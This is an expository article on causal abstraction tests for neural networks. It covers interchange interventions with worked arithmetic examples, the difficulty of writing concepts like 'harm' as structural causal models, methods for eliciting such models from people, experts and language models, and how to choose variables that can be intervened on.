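# Writing Human Concepts as Causal Models for Abstraction Tests

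## What a causal abstraction test requires of a human concept

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simple description of the same system that agree about what would happen if someone changed part of it. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by the motion of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure. The simple description is an abstraction of the detailed one if, after the gas is heated, the physicist gets the same temperature by working out the new motions and computing it from them as by reasoning about temperature directly.

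Researchers have recently applied the idea to neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training. Anyone with the file can read every number in the network, but a person can learn very little from them. In a causal abstraction test, a researcher writes down a simpler procedure and checks whether the network carries it out. Many published tests concern small tasks, such as adding numbers or comparing shapes. Extending the test to concepts like harm, a person, or the same object at two different times depends on whether somebody can first write those concepts in the form the test needs.

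### Two causal models and a map between them

That form is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that sets its value from other variables and noise (chance influences the model doesn't explain). *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables B1 and B2 record whether each bulb is shining, and L records whether there is light in the room. The functions are B1 = E1, B2 = E2 and L = OR(B1, B2, E3), where each E is a fair coin toss and E3 can stand for daylight. Without any intervention, the room is light with probability 7/8.

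An intervention replaces a variable's function, usually with a fixed value, and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Removing the first bulb changes B1 = E1 to B1 = 0 and leaves the other two functions unchanged, and the chance of light drops to three in four. The people in the example can remove bulbs, but they cannot reach the switch and have no curtains. So the permitted interventions are removing either bulb, both, or neither, but not turning a bulb on or darkening the window. Rubenstein and colleagues include the list of permitted interventions in the model itself.

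A neural network fits the same definition. Each unit is a variable, and its function is typically a weighted sum of earlier units followed by a simple non-linear step. There is usually no noise, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) leave probability out of their version of the theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They also point out that an experimenter can measure and set any part of a network exactly, unlike in the study of weather or brains.

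The network is then the low-level system, and the model that a person writes to express a concept is the high-level model. An alignment map connects them. It is a function that takes states of the low-level system to values of the high-level variables, so that a certain pattern of activity over two hundred units might come out as the number 9. The requirement on the whole arrangement is causal consistency: intervening below and then mapping up gives the same result as mapping up and then intervening above. In symbols,

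$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L_i$ is the low-level system after intervention $i$, Solve works out the values of all the variables, $\tau$ is the alignment map, and $\omega$ takes each low-level intervention to its high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the two sides of the equation as two routes that start from one low-level intervention and have to end at the same place.

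The theory grew partly out of a concern about variables that summarize others badly. Medical researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind a diet raises. No function from total cholesterol to heart disease can therefore be consistent with a model that treats LDL and HDL separately.

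Their condition for a good summary is that some suitable choice of $\omega$ makes the equation above hold for every permitted intervention. Beckers and Halpern found this condition too weak, because choosing the map between interventions separately from the map between states can hide differences that matter. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) works through a case in which the equation still holds after the high-level model loses a causal link. Beckers and Halpern proposed that the alignment map determine which high-level intervention a low-level one stands for. In their strictest version, constructive abstraction, the alignment map also sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable.

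Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and turned it into an experimental method. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find that there is still no consensus on which of several closely related definitions of abstraction suits which situation.

### One exchange, with numbers

Suppose a network has learned to add three digits. A person doing the sum might add the first two and then add the third, and one can guess that the network does the same. Written as a high-level model with inputs a, b and c, the guess is:

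S = a + b

output = S + c

The network's answers cannot confirm this, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers. The experimenter has to test S directly. Geiger and colleagues do this with an interchange intervention, which runs a system on one input while setting part of it to the value that part takes on another input.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the high-level model on the base input again but hold S at 9, the third digit is still 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This differs from the correct sum for either input, and we can calculate it before testing the network.

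Next, the experimenter picks a location in the network that might hold S, such as a group of units in a middle layer. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity there. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the activity at that location with the recording, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the network outputs 12, its output matches the high-level model's. An output of 15 would suggest that the location already held the full sum, and an output of 6 would suggest that it held nothing the later layers use.

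A 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each digit of this source input exceeds the matching base digit by three, so carrying over any two digits raises the answer by six. A location that held a + c would produce 12 as well. The source input (7, 5, 4) does better:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
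| a alone | 9 | 12 |
| a + b, as in the high-level model | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

This is why experimenters run many pairs and report a rate. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the system and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,v)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[L_v(u) = H_v(u)\big]$$

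Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the base input, $v$ is the source input, and $L_v(u)$ and $H_v(u)$ are the outputs of the network and the high-level model after the exchange. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs. If the outputs match on 900,000 of them, the accuracy is 0.9. If the location actually held a + c, the outputs would match on 67,000 pairs (6.7%), because they match only when b minus c is the same in both inputs. The pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is one example.

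Chance agreement is far more common with a yes-or-no output, because two unrelated procedures will often give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, includes an example. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 exchanges with one source input and 531,441 with two. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to follow the model, and every exchange gave the predicted output.

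A trained network may fit a high-level model only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) further trained GPT-2 small, an early twelve-layer language model from OpenAI, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested several high-level models on each layer by exchanging a 256-dimensional slice of the layer's activity that an automatic search had selected. The network represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their full sum remained at layer 11. In the layers between, the model that computes a + b first fitted only partly. It still fitted better than those that start with a + c or b + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number cannot affect how it processes the second.

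One high-level model passed perfectly at every layer, but it was the least informative of them. Its only intermediate variable is the whole sum, which it copies to the output, so it has almost no way to fail the test.

### Why the test looked useful for ontology identification

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI system's model of the world corresponds to the concepts humans use. A system may predict the world very well using variables that no human would have chosen, and then nobody can identify the part that represents a person or somebody getting hurt.

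The problem is central to the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, and causal abstraction is an appealing approach to it. A common way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that tries to read the concept from the network's internal activity. Probes pick up correlations, so they can find information the network doesn't use. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe does this. An interchange intervention cannot succeed across many pairs by finding unused information, because the output changes only if the network uses what the experimenter swapped in. Passing the test would therefore show both where a variable is represented and what role it plays, for example that this state stands for S and the later layers add c to it. Doing the same for "person" or "harm" would be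 a large step, at least if the alignment map is restricted, since there is a proof that the test is uninformative when the map has no restrictions.

### What the person has to write down

All of this starts from a high-level model that somebody has already written. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that anyone who explains a system by a computation is committed, perhaps without noticing, to some causal reading of that computation. The test forces the commitment into the open. The human side must supply four things:

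1. Variables, with their possible values. In the sum, a, b and c run from 0 to 9, S from 0 to 18, and the output from 0 to 27.
2. A function for each variable that depends on others. Here these are S = a + b and output = S + c.
3. The permitted interventions. For the sum, an experimenter may set S to any value that it takes on some input.
4. A link to the system's inputs and outputs, which fixes what the network receives when a is 4 and how to read an answer off it. Where a network gives a probability for each possible answer, the link can be the rule of taking the most probable one, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

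The location of S is not on the list. Finding it is the experimenter's job, and a computer can do much of the searching.

When a concept is a sum, it is easy to overlook the need to specify which interventions are permitted. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. Running an advertisement makes sense at both levels, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes does not, because it is unclear how this would change the group totals. The high-level model is therefore sound only with a list of permitted interventions that excludes such changes.

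Internal states also get all their human meaning from their link to inputs that people have already translated. In the procedure that Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction*, the pattern of activity that appears on (4, 5, 6) means S = 9 because S is 9 in the high-level model on that input. Nobody inspects the pattern to decide what it means. If the same pattern appeared on (1, 2, 3), it would also have to mean S = 3, and the abstraction would fail.

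Some tasks come with most of this done. In the main experiment of their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues had networks judge how two English sentences full of words like "every" and "no" were logically related. The program that labelled the sentence pairs already used a tree of reasoning steps, so the researchers could use that tree as their high-level model. A network based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88% of the pairs right and turned out to follow part of the tree. A weaker network of an older type got 46% right and showed no such structure.

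Nothing of the kind exists for "harm". Suppose the base input is a short text about a surgeon who cuts open a consenting patient to remove an inflamed appendix, and the source input is about a robber who stabs a stranger in the same part of the body. Most people would call the robber's act harm but not the surgeon's, and they could label thousands of such texts. So harm has a rough link to inputs and outputs. The input is a text, and the output is a yes or no that can be compared with people's answers.

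To carry something over from the robber's story to the surgeon's, the experimenter has to name it. It might be the wound, the missing consent, the intention, or how the victim fares afterwards compared with how he would have fared otherwise. The ordinary word "harm" doesn't specify which variables to use, or whether harm itself is a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. There is also no agreed function that takes wound, consent and later health to a verdict in the way that S + c takes 9 and 3 to 12. The permitted interventions are unclear too. "Make the operation harmful and change nothing else" could mean taking away the patient's consent, letting the wound go septic, or giving her a healthy appendix to begin with, and these changes have different consequences.

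Three of the four requirements are missing, so nobody can work out beforehand what the network should answer when a piece of the robber's story is swapped into the surgeon's. No answer can therefore count against the hypothesis, whereas in the sum, an output of 15 would have counted against it because the causal model gives 12.

A researcher could easily recover a prediction by writing a model with one intermediate variable, harm, that takes its value from the labels people give and passes it straight to the output. That model would formally meet all four requirements. It corresponds to the whole-sum model that passed at every layer of GPT-2 small. It might show where a network stores its verdict, but it wouldn't show how the network reaches that verdict.

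## Drawing out the causal structure people attach to a concept

A more informative model of harm needs variables between the text and the verdict. The obvious source is people who use the word, since they easily tell the surgeon from the robber and so must be relying on some difference between the two. A researcher can study their judgements, question experts in organized sessions, or have a language model write a draft. She can also try to learn the high-level model from the network itself, without a human draft.

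### What people's judgements reveal

Psychologists have found that people see causal links among the features of many categories. Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues described an invented animal, the rooban, which eats fruit, has sticky feet and builds nests in trees. They told some participants that eating fruit makes the feet sticky, and that sticky feet let the animal build its nests. These participants then judged animals that each lacked one of the three features. They were least willing to call an animal a rooban if it didn't eat fruit, and most willing if it lacked only the nest-building. People give a feature more weight than the features it causes, a pattern Ahn calls the causal status effect.

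In his causal-model theory, published in 2003, Bob Rehder goes further and proposes that people represent a category as a set of features joined by causal links, and judge whether something belongs to it by how likely those links would be to produce it. In his experiments, also with invented categories, participants gave an animal a lower membership rating if it had a cause without its usual effect, beyond the penalty for the missing feature itself. A category in Rehder's sense is close to a high-level model, with features as variables and causal links as functions. The results show that people use a causal model of a category when they have one. But because the researchers taught participants the links, we still don't know what model, if any, an ordinary speaker has of harm.

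Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, looked for causal models that people build without being taught. Their participants learned to predict an outcome and then answered an unexpected question. In the first experiment, 482 people saw black or white cubes and cylinders on a machine that only some objects turn on. For most participants, either shape alone or colour alone determined whether an object turned on the machine. After up to 16 rounds of predictions, the researchers asked which of four pictures they had just seen.

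In the two main conditions, 45% of people picked the right object. Another 30% picked a wrong object that would have had the same effect on the machine, such as a white cube instead of a black one when every cube turns it on. Fewer people made the opposite mistake of getting the irrelevant feature right and the relevant one wrong, but the difference was statistically significant only among those who got no feedback on the last round. People who had only two rounds, too few to learn the rule, remembered the object better.

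In the second experiment, 359 people watched videos of a cube sliding down a ramp and predicted whether it would cross a finish line. The colours of the cube and the ramp indicated their friction. Both colours together determined which of four positions the cube stopped at, but in the basic version one colour was enough to tell whether it crossed the line. Shin and colleagues then asked for the exact position. When the cube had stopped next to the line, an estimated 90% of the wrong answers after 16 rounds were on the correct side of it. After four rounds the figure was 73%, although they had predicted no preference for the correct side after so little practice.

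A further group saw essentially the same videos with the finish line one position further along, and their errors reversed: they confused the second position with the third more often than with the first. What people keep in their simplified model depends on what they are trying to predict. A juror has to consider whether the robber's victim consented, but someone who only wants to know whether the victim needs a doctor can ignore consent. Anyone studying how people structure harm should decide what the model is for before asking them.

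Neither experiment proves that people had a causal model, since they could have learned simple associations between colours and outcomes. The third experiment, with 239 people, was meant to separate the two explanations. Participants saw only still pictures of the cube before and after it moved. For half of them the ramp sloped down towards the finish line. For the other half it faced away, and the cube still ended up on the finish-line side, as if something had pushed it up the slope. Both groups learned to predict the outcome about equally well, reaching roughly 80% accuracy. Then they predicted where cubes would end up in new scenes, some of them with the ramp turned round. Shin and colleagues sorted people by the story that fitted their answers:

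| Story that fits all of a person's answers | Ramp faced the line in training | Ramp faced away in training |
|---|---|---|
| The cube slides down the ramp | 95 people | 7 people |
| Something pushes the cube towards the line | 6 | 27 |
| The ramp drives the cube up its slope | 0 | 45 |
| None of these | 19 | 40 |

The two groups in the last column (27 and 45) had seen the same kind of evidence, and their explanations give the same predictions for all of it. The predictions differ only when someone turns the ramp around. The network that adds three digits posed the same problem. If people can differ in this way about a cube on a ramp, they can probably differ about harm while agreeing on every ordinary case.

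The statistical case for causal stories is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Shin and colleagues fitted two mathematical models to people's choices. One weighs the three stories by their initial plausibility and the evidence from training, and the other combines features without any story. The first model's predictions correlated with the choices at 0.97 and the second's at 0.96, although the second needed 16 adjustable parameters and the first only 7. How people generalized is better evidence. People trained with the ordinary ramp gave mirror-image answers when it turned round, but people trained with the backward ramp did not. The feature-based model cannot reproduce this difference, but it has no term for the ramp's direction in the new scene, so a richer feature-based model might.

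The researchers also wrote the three stories themselves. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how people come up with candidate stories or decide which variables to include. Somebody writing a model of harm needs that explanation most.

### Why asking people directly is not enough

Asking people for their causal model would be quicker, but twelve studies that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 give a reason for caution. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 items, mostly devices, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few, such as a zipper or a flush toilet, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including facts, procedures and the plots of films.

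A person who feels sure that she knows what makes an act harmful may therefore find, when she has to write the functions down, that she knows only parts of them. She may also fill the gaps on the spot, giving the researcher a model she didn't have before the interview. The ramp experiment is a similar reason for caution. People's choices followed a pattern, but when Shin and colleagues asked them to explain those choices, only 23% of the answers mentioned a mechanism such as friction or force, by a keyword count. In as many answers, people said they had guessed, and nearly half of the answers mentioned neither the cube nor the ramp.

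The illusion may be larger or smaller for moral concepts like harm than for devices like zippers. Still, it seems sensible to treat people's verdicts on particular cases as the main data and their explanations as suggestions for variables. The researcher can then check a draft model against people's judgements about altered cases. Because the illusion is weaker for plots, it may also help to ask people to describe what happened to the patient and the victim, and why it matters, before asking for a general theory.

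### Building a model with experts

When people have specialist knowledge, more organized questioning can reveal more of it. In *Causal knowledge engineering*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe building models of COVID-19 with medical experts between March and July 2020, when there was little reliable data. They used causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. In a complete network, each variable also has a table or formula that gives the probability of each of its values, depending on the variables that point to it.

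The modellers began by writing down what the models were for, such as predicting how hospital patients would fare. They reviewed existing work, including their own earlier model of pneumonia in children, recruited specialists and drew a rough map of the whole subject. They then chose a smaller topic from the map and fixed its endpoints. For the respiratory system, the endpoints were the virus entering the upper throat and the failure of several organs. They could then easily limit the model by leaving out anything that didn't lie on a path between the two.

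Next, Mascaro and colleagues made a quick draft for their own use and cut it down to a template that the experts could correct. They found that a group workshop works well with three to eight experts and lasts two to four hours. A facilitator edits the diagram on screen and attaches notes to the arrows as people talk. Afterwards the modellers tidy the diagram and take it to experts individually. Mascaro and colleagues also recommend adding rough probabilities, even invented ones, so that the experts can see how the model behaves and object to it. The modellers then repeat whatever steps are needed to address the objections.

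More rigid methods did worse. Before the first workshop, the modellers sent out a survey of 95 questions about causes and their strengths, but many experts struggled to answer because they disagreed with the assumptions behind the questions. The modellers also prepared a template for the timing of immune responses and checked it with one expert, but they abandoned it early in the workshop because its assumptions about time hindered the work. Modellers also can't ask about every possibility, since 20 variables allow 20 × 19 = 380 possible arrows and about 2²⁴⁰ diagrams without loops. Mascaro and colleagues consider finding the variables harder than finding the arrows.

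The experts often disagreed. In a workshop people may agree out of politeness or to save time, so the modellers met each expert one-to-one to explore their view in depth and check whether the model could accommodate it. When it couldn't, they could keep contradictory models side by side. Experts eventually validated four of the seven networks. The immune response network remained as several drafts because the experts had competing, plausible accounts of the key processes. Within a single model, the person leading the work made the final decisions, with help from an advisory expert.

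Keeping separate drafts would also suit the concept of harm, since merging them for the sake of agreement could produce a model that nobody holds. One draft might make consent decisive, and another the victim's later health. A researcher could test a network against each, much as Pîslar and colleagues tested several orders of addition.

The comparison with medicine is limited because further research may show which account of the immune response is right, but no laboratory result will settle whether consent belongs in the concept of harm. It is also unclear who the experts on harm would be, since lawyers, philosophers and nurses all use the word with some care, but not always in the same way.

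Even if people agreed fully, the modeller would still have to choose how much detail to include. Mascaro and colleagues show that a modeller can draw the route from infection to organ failure as a single arrow or as a chain with many intermediate steps, and every version can be correct. Which version is better depends on where someone may want to intervene.

### Drafts by language models

All this takes months of expert time, but a language model can produce a draft in seconds. Mascaro and colleagues suggest consulting a language model as another kind of expert, provided someone finds independent support for what it contributes. In another line of research, the language model writes the causal model itself.

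*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes representing human thinking with probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that include random choices. Each piece of reasoning combines a model of how situations of a certain kind come about, the evidence in a particular case, and a question. A program about the surgeon might choose at random whether the patient has appendicitis, whether she consents, whether the surgeon operates, and how she recovers, with each step depending on earlier ones. To answer whether the operation left her better off, a computer can run the program many times, keep the runs that agree with the text, and compare her health in those runs with her health in runs without an operation. Such a program is close to a structural causal model, and one can intervene on it by replacing a line. The paper cites earlier studies that used such programs to model a wide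 range of human inferences.

The language model turns a verbal description into the program. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) tests a system in which the language model retrieves relevant background knowledge and writes a new program for each situation, and the program then does the reasoning. The test uses short stories about sporting events. To judge them, a reader has to follow an unfamiliar causal set-up, draw on general knowledge, and take account of observations that bring in new variables. The system's judgements matched people's better than those of the language model alone, whether the language model answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning.

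This is encouraging for anyone who needs a first draft. But the comparison covers only final judgements, and two programs with different variables can reach the same judgement. Programs written for different stories may also have different variables, which is a problem for a causal abstraction test. If consent appeared in the surgeon's program but not in the robber's, there would be no value to carry from one to the other. Someone would have to merge many such drafts into a single model that covers all the inputs.

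If the network under test is a language model, the test may also be circular, because the network may have learned from much the same text as the model that wrote the draft. A good match between them would then be weak evidence that either has the human concept, so people's own judgements are still needed as a check.

### Learning the model from the network

In all these methods, somebody proposes a high-level model before looking inside the network. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead try to learn one from measurements of the low-level system. They point out that experts can propose a procedure for adding numbers because they have mastered addition, but may have none to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

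Saulus and colleagues assume that the units of a system affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor takes its value from some units and affects others. They prove that, for such a system, the model containing only the factors is a causal abstraction of the model containing only the units. Causal consistency holds when fixing a unit is paired with a high-level intervention that changes the function of every factor the unit feeds into.

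Nobody can observe the factors directly, so the next thing to prove is that the data determine them. This requires what Saulus and colleagues call anchors. Every factor must have at least one unit that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one unit that depends on it and no other factor. Here is a small example with six units and two factors, in which Z1 feeds units 4 and 5, and Z2 feeds units 5 and 6:

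| Unit | Factors it feeds | Units it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | Z2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | Z1 and Z2 | 4, 5, 6 |

Suppose a researcher can see only the last column. The list for unit 3 contains both of the others, so it could come from a combination of factors. The lists for units 1 and 2 contain no shorter list, so each must belong to a single factor. In the same way she can find the units that feed each factor, by looking at what affects units 4 and 6. In general, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if unit $i$ affects unit $j$, $Q_{ik}$ be 1 if unit $i$ feeds factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ be 1 if factor $k$ feeds unit $j$. Then

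$$A_{ij} = 1 \iff Q_{ik} = 1 \text{ and } R_{jk} = 1 \text{ for some } k$$

and with anchors, only one choice of $Q$ and $R$ fits $A$, apart from the numbering of the factors. Under some standard assumptions about the data, and if at least two units feed each factor, one can often recover $A$ itself.

The wiring still doesn't determine what the values of a factor mean. Suppose one factor in an adding network holds S = a + b. A second model could hold 50 − 2S in its place and adjust the later functions to undo the change, and no measurement of the units could distinguish the two models. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor is a weighted sum of units plus a constant, the only such changes are stretching, shifting and reversing the scale. Without an assumption of this kind, any one-to-one recoding of the values is possible.

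In simulations where the true factors were known, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with them when the functions into the factors, the functions out of them, or both were linear. When both were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, as one would expect if the method can recover the values only up to a recoding. If the learned functions are smooth enough, the average violation of causal consistency has an upper bound that shrinks as the fit to the data improves. These results assume that the researcher knows the number of factors in advance.

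Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on five small trained networks that decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. A person would check that the last digit is even and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers had the method extract three factors from the 96 internal units. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and only 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, reached at most 0.14.

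To interpret the factors, the researchers needed a list of concepts they had written beforehand. The proofs show that the method can find the factors through which the network's units interact if the assumptions hold, but not that people have a word for any of them. There is also no general reason for training to make a network divide the world as people do. If the learning went well, a model learned from a network should pass a causal abstraction test on that network, but we would learn nothing about harm from the pass until someone compared the model's variables with a human account of harm.

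Learning can still help once such an account exists. Saulus and colleagues note that the weak match for divisibility by 3 may mean that the method failed, or that the networks rely on a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. If a learned factor in a network that judges stories strongly affected the verdict but matched neither consent nor injury, the researcher could examine that factor for something her draft had left out, or for a rule that no person would use.

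## Choosing variables and values that can be intervened on

A first draft of a model of harm will probably have words like "injury", "consent" and "well-being" where the test needs variables. The researcher still has to decide what values each word can take and what changing a value would mean.

### From a word to a variable

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, point out that whether today's temperature affects tomorrow's depends on what "the temperature" refers to. The average temperature over the whole region has a large effect, while the temperature of the air in a small cube around the thermometer has a negligible one. People rarely need to choose between the two because they nearly always agree, but they differ as soon as somebody holds a lighter under the thermometer. The severity of an injury is similarly ambiguous. It could refer to the size of the wound,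 the pain or the time it takes to heal. These usually go together, but a painkiller acts directly only on the pain.

More than one set of variables can describe a system, even when the system is fully understood. For example, the sum and difference of two numbers a and b carry the same information as a and b themselves. Raising a by 2 changes one variable in the original description but two in the new one, so the choice of variables affects what counts as a single intervention. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends an earlier result of this kind to linear causal models in general. The result suggests that no set of variables is the correct one, and the paper asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simple models, can narrow the choice.

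Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are still better than others for finding causes. His criteria include these:

- An intervention on the variable should have a definite effect on the other variables.
- People should be able to change each variable separately. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else fail this test, because they have to add up to 24.
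- Other things being equal, people should be able to measure the variable and act on it, as they can with the pressure of a gas.
- The relations between the variables should hold in a wide range of circumstances.
- The model should need few arrows.

Most of these criteria concern how a variable relates to others, so a researcher can't check "injury" against them in isolation. Woodward still does not consider causation a matter of taste, because once a researcher has chosen a broad goal, such as explanation rather than prediction, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. The criteria can also conflict. For example, total cholesterol is easy to measure and keeps a model small, but an intervention on it has no definite effect on heart disease.

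### Total cholesterol with numbers

Suppose that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so that the risk in per cent is

$$\mathrm{risk} = 10 + 0.1 \times \mathrm{LDL} - 0.2 \times \mathrm{HDL}$$

The coefficients are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from medical research. A patient starts with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, and her total then rises by 20:

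| What rises | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 130 | 50 | 180 | 13% |
| LDL only | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| HDL only | 130 | 70 | 200 | 9% |
| Both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 12% |

An intervention on a coarse variable is ambiguous if people can carry it out in several ways that have different effects. Setting total cholesterol to 200 is ambiguous in this sense. Measuring the total more precisely would not remove the ambiguity, because it is exactly 200 whichever way is used.

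The idea comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented example, LDL and HDL can each be low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The probability of heart disease across the whole population is 0.484. If someone sets total cholesterol to medium, that probability becomes 0.8 if she does it by making LDL high and HDL low, but 0.1 if she makes LDL low and HDL high.

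A randomized trial would not expose the problem. If the trial used a drug that produced the favourable mix, the result would be 0.1, and the researchers could not tell from the data that another drug with the same effect on the total might give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call such a single number misleading. They prefer to report both numbers, put probabilities on the underlying values, or answer "can't tell".

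They then change the example so that the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total. Now the intervention has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the intervention's effect on that disease still depends on how someone reaches the medium total. Similarly, a coarse variable for injury might work in a model that predicts blame but fail in one that predicts the length of a hospital stay.

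A poor variable can also lead a researcher to the wrong causal structure. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider data on total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The two kinds of cholesterol are independent in the example, so the diseases are too. Among people with the same total, however, the diseases are related, because someone with a medium total and low HDL must have high LDL. Two independent causes of one effect would produce the same pattern, so standard search algorithms would output a diagram in which the diseases cause the cholesterol level.

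### When an intervention is well defined

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes a two-part test that applies beyond cases like cholesterol. First, the effect of X on Y must be reasonably definite under ideal interventions, which act on Y only through X and have no connection with Y's other causes. Second, the intervention a researcher actually has must allow her to work out that effect, directly or indirectly. Dong describes this as a sketch, not a rigorous definition, and most of his paper concerns the ways an intervention can fail.

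The variable may be heterogeneous, like total cholesterol, so that different ways of setting it have different effects. The effect may also vary with the context. Two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, so an ecologist can compare habitats with similar interactions. Dong suspects that all high-level variables are heterogeneous to some extent, so a researcher has to judge whether the differences in effect are small enough to accept.

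In other cases people disagree about what the variable includes. If C is part of X on one account but not on another, an intervention on X changes C only on the first account, and further data may not settle which account is right. Dong's main example is race, since people dispute whether it includes ancestry and upbringing. A researcher can avoid the dispute by defining a simpler variable, but it may no longer be the one she wanted to study.

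Finally, an intervention can be ham-handed, meaning that it affects Y by a route that bypasses X. Exercise and dieting both reduce obesity, but they also affect mortality in other ways, so trials of the two can give different results. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman concluded in 2008 that interventions on obesity are not well defined. Dong replies that the side effects of exercise and dieting might explain the whole difference between the results, in which case obesity could still have a definite effect of its own. For example, if an exercise programme prevented five deaths per thousand people, and other evidence showed that it prevented two of them by means other than reducing obesity, then preventing the other three would be the effect of reducing obesity.

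Interventions on a neural network can also be ham-handed, even though the experimenter sets every unit exactly. If the activity she copies from the robber's story represents both the injury and the missing consent, the output may change because of the consent, and she will wrongly attribute the change to the injury.

### When the direction of causation depends on the actions

Ambiguity can affect more than the size of an effect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe four quantities, of which X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2, and ask whether the average of the Xs causes the average of the Ys. To make this concrete, suppose Ann's mood determines how well she sleeps, while Ben's sleep determines his mood. Each quantity has a score, and whenever the cause rises by two points, so does its effect. Four actions then change the couple's averages as follows:

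| Action | Average mood | Average sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Ann's mood by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Ann's sleep by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise Ben's sleep by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Ben's mood by 2 | +1 | 0 |

Someone who can act only on Ann will find that average mood affects average sleep and not the reverse, while someone who can act only on Ben will find the opposite. Neither is mistaken, and studying Ann and Ben more closely would not show which way the arrow should point. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

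They propose to start from a list of elementary actions and use it to define the direction of causation. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. By this definition, average mood causes average sleep when the list has only Ann's two actions, but neither average causes the other when it has all four. This dependence on the list is another reason to make the permitted interventions part of the model, as Rubenstein and colleagues do. For a word like "harm", though, it is hard to decide which real actions belong on the list.

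### What to do with an ambiguous variable

The most obvious remedy is to split the ambiguous variable or its values. A modeller can replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, or keep one variable and divide the value "medium" into "medium with high LDL" and "medium with high HDL". Holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't remove the ambiguity from total cholesterol, because, as Dong notes, this is an intervention on HDL.

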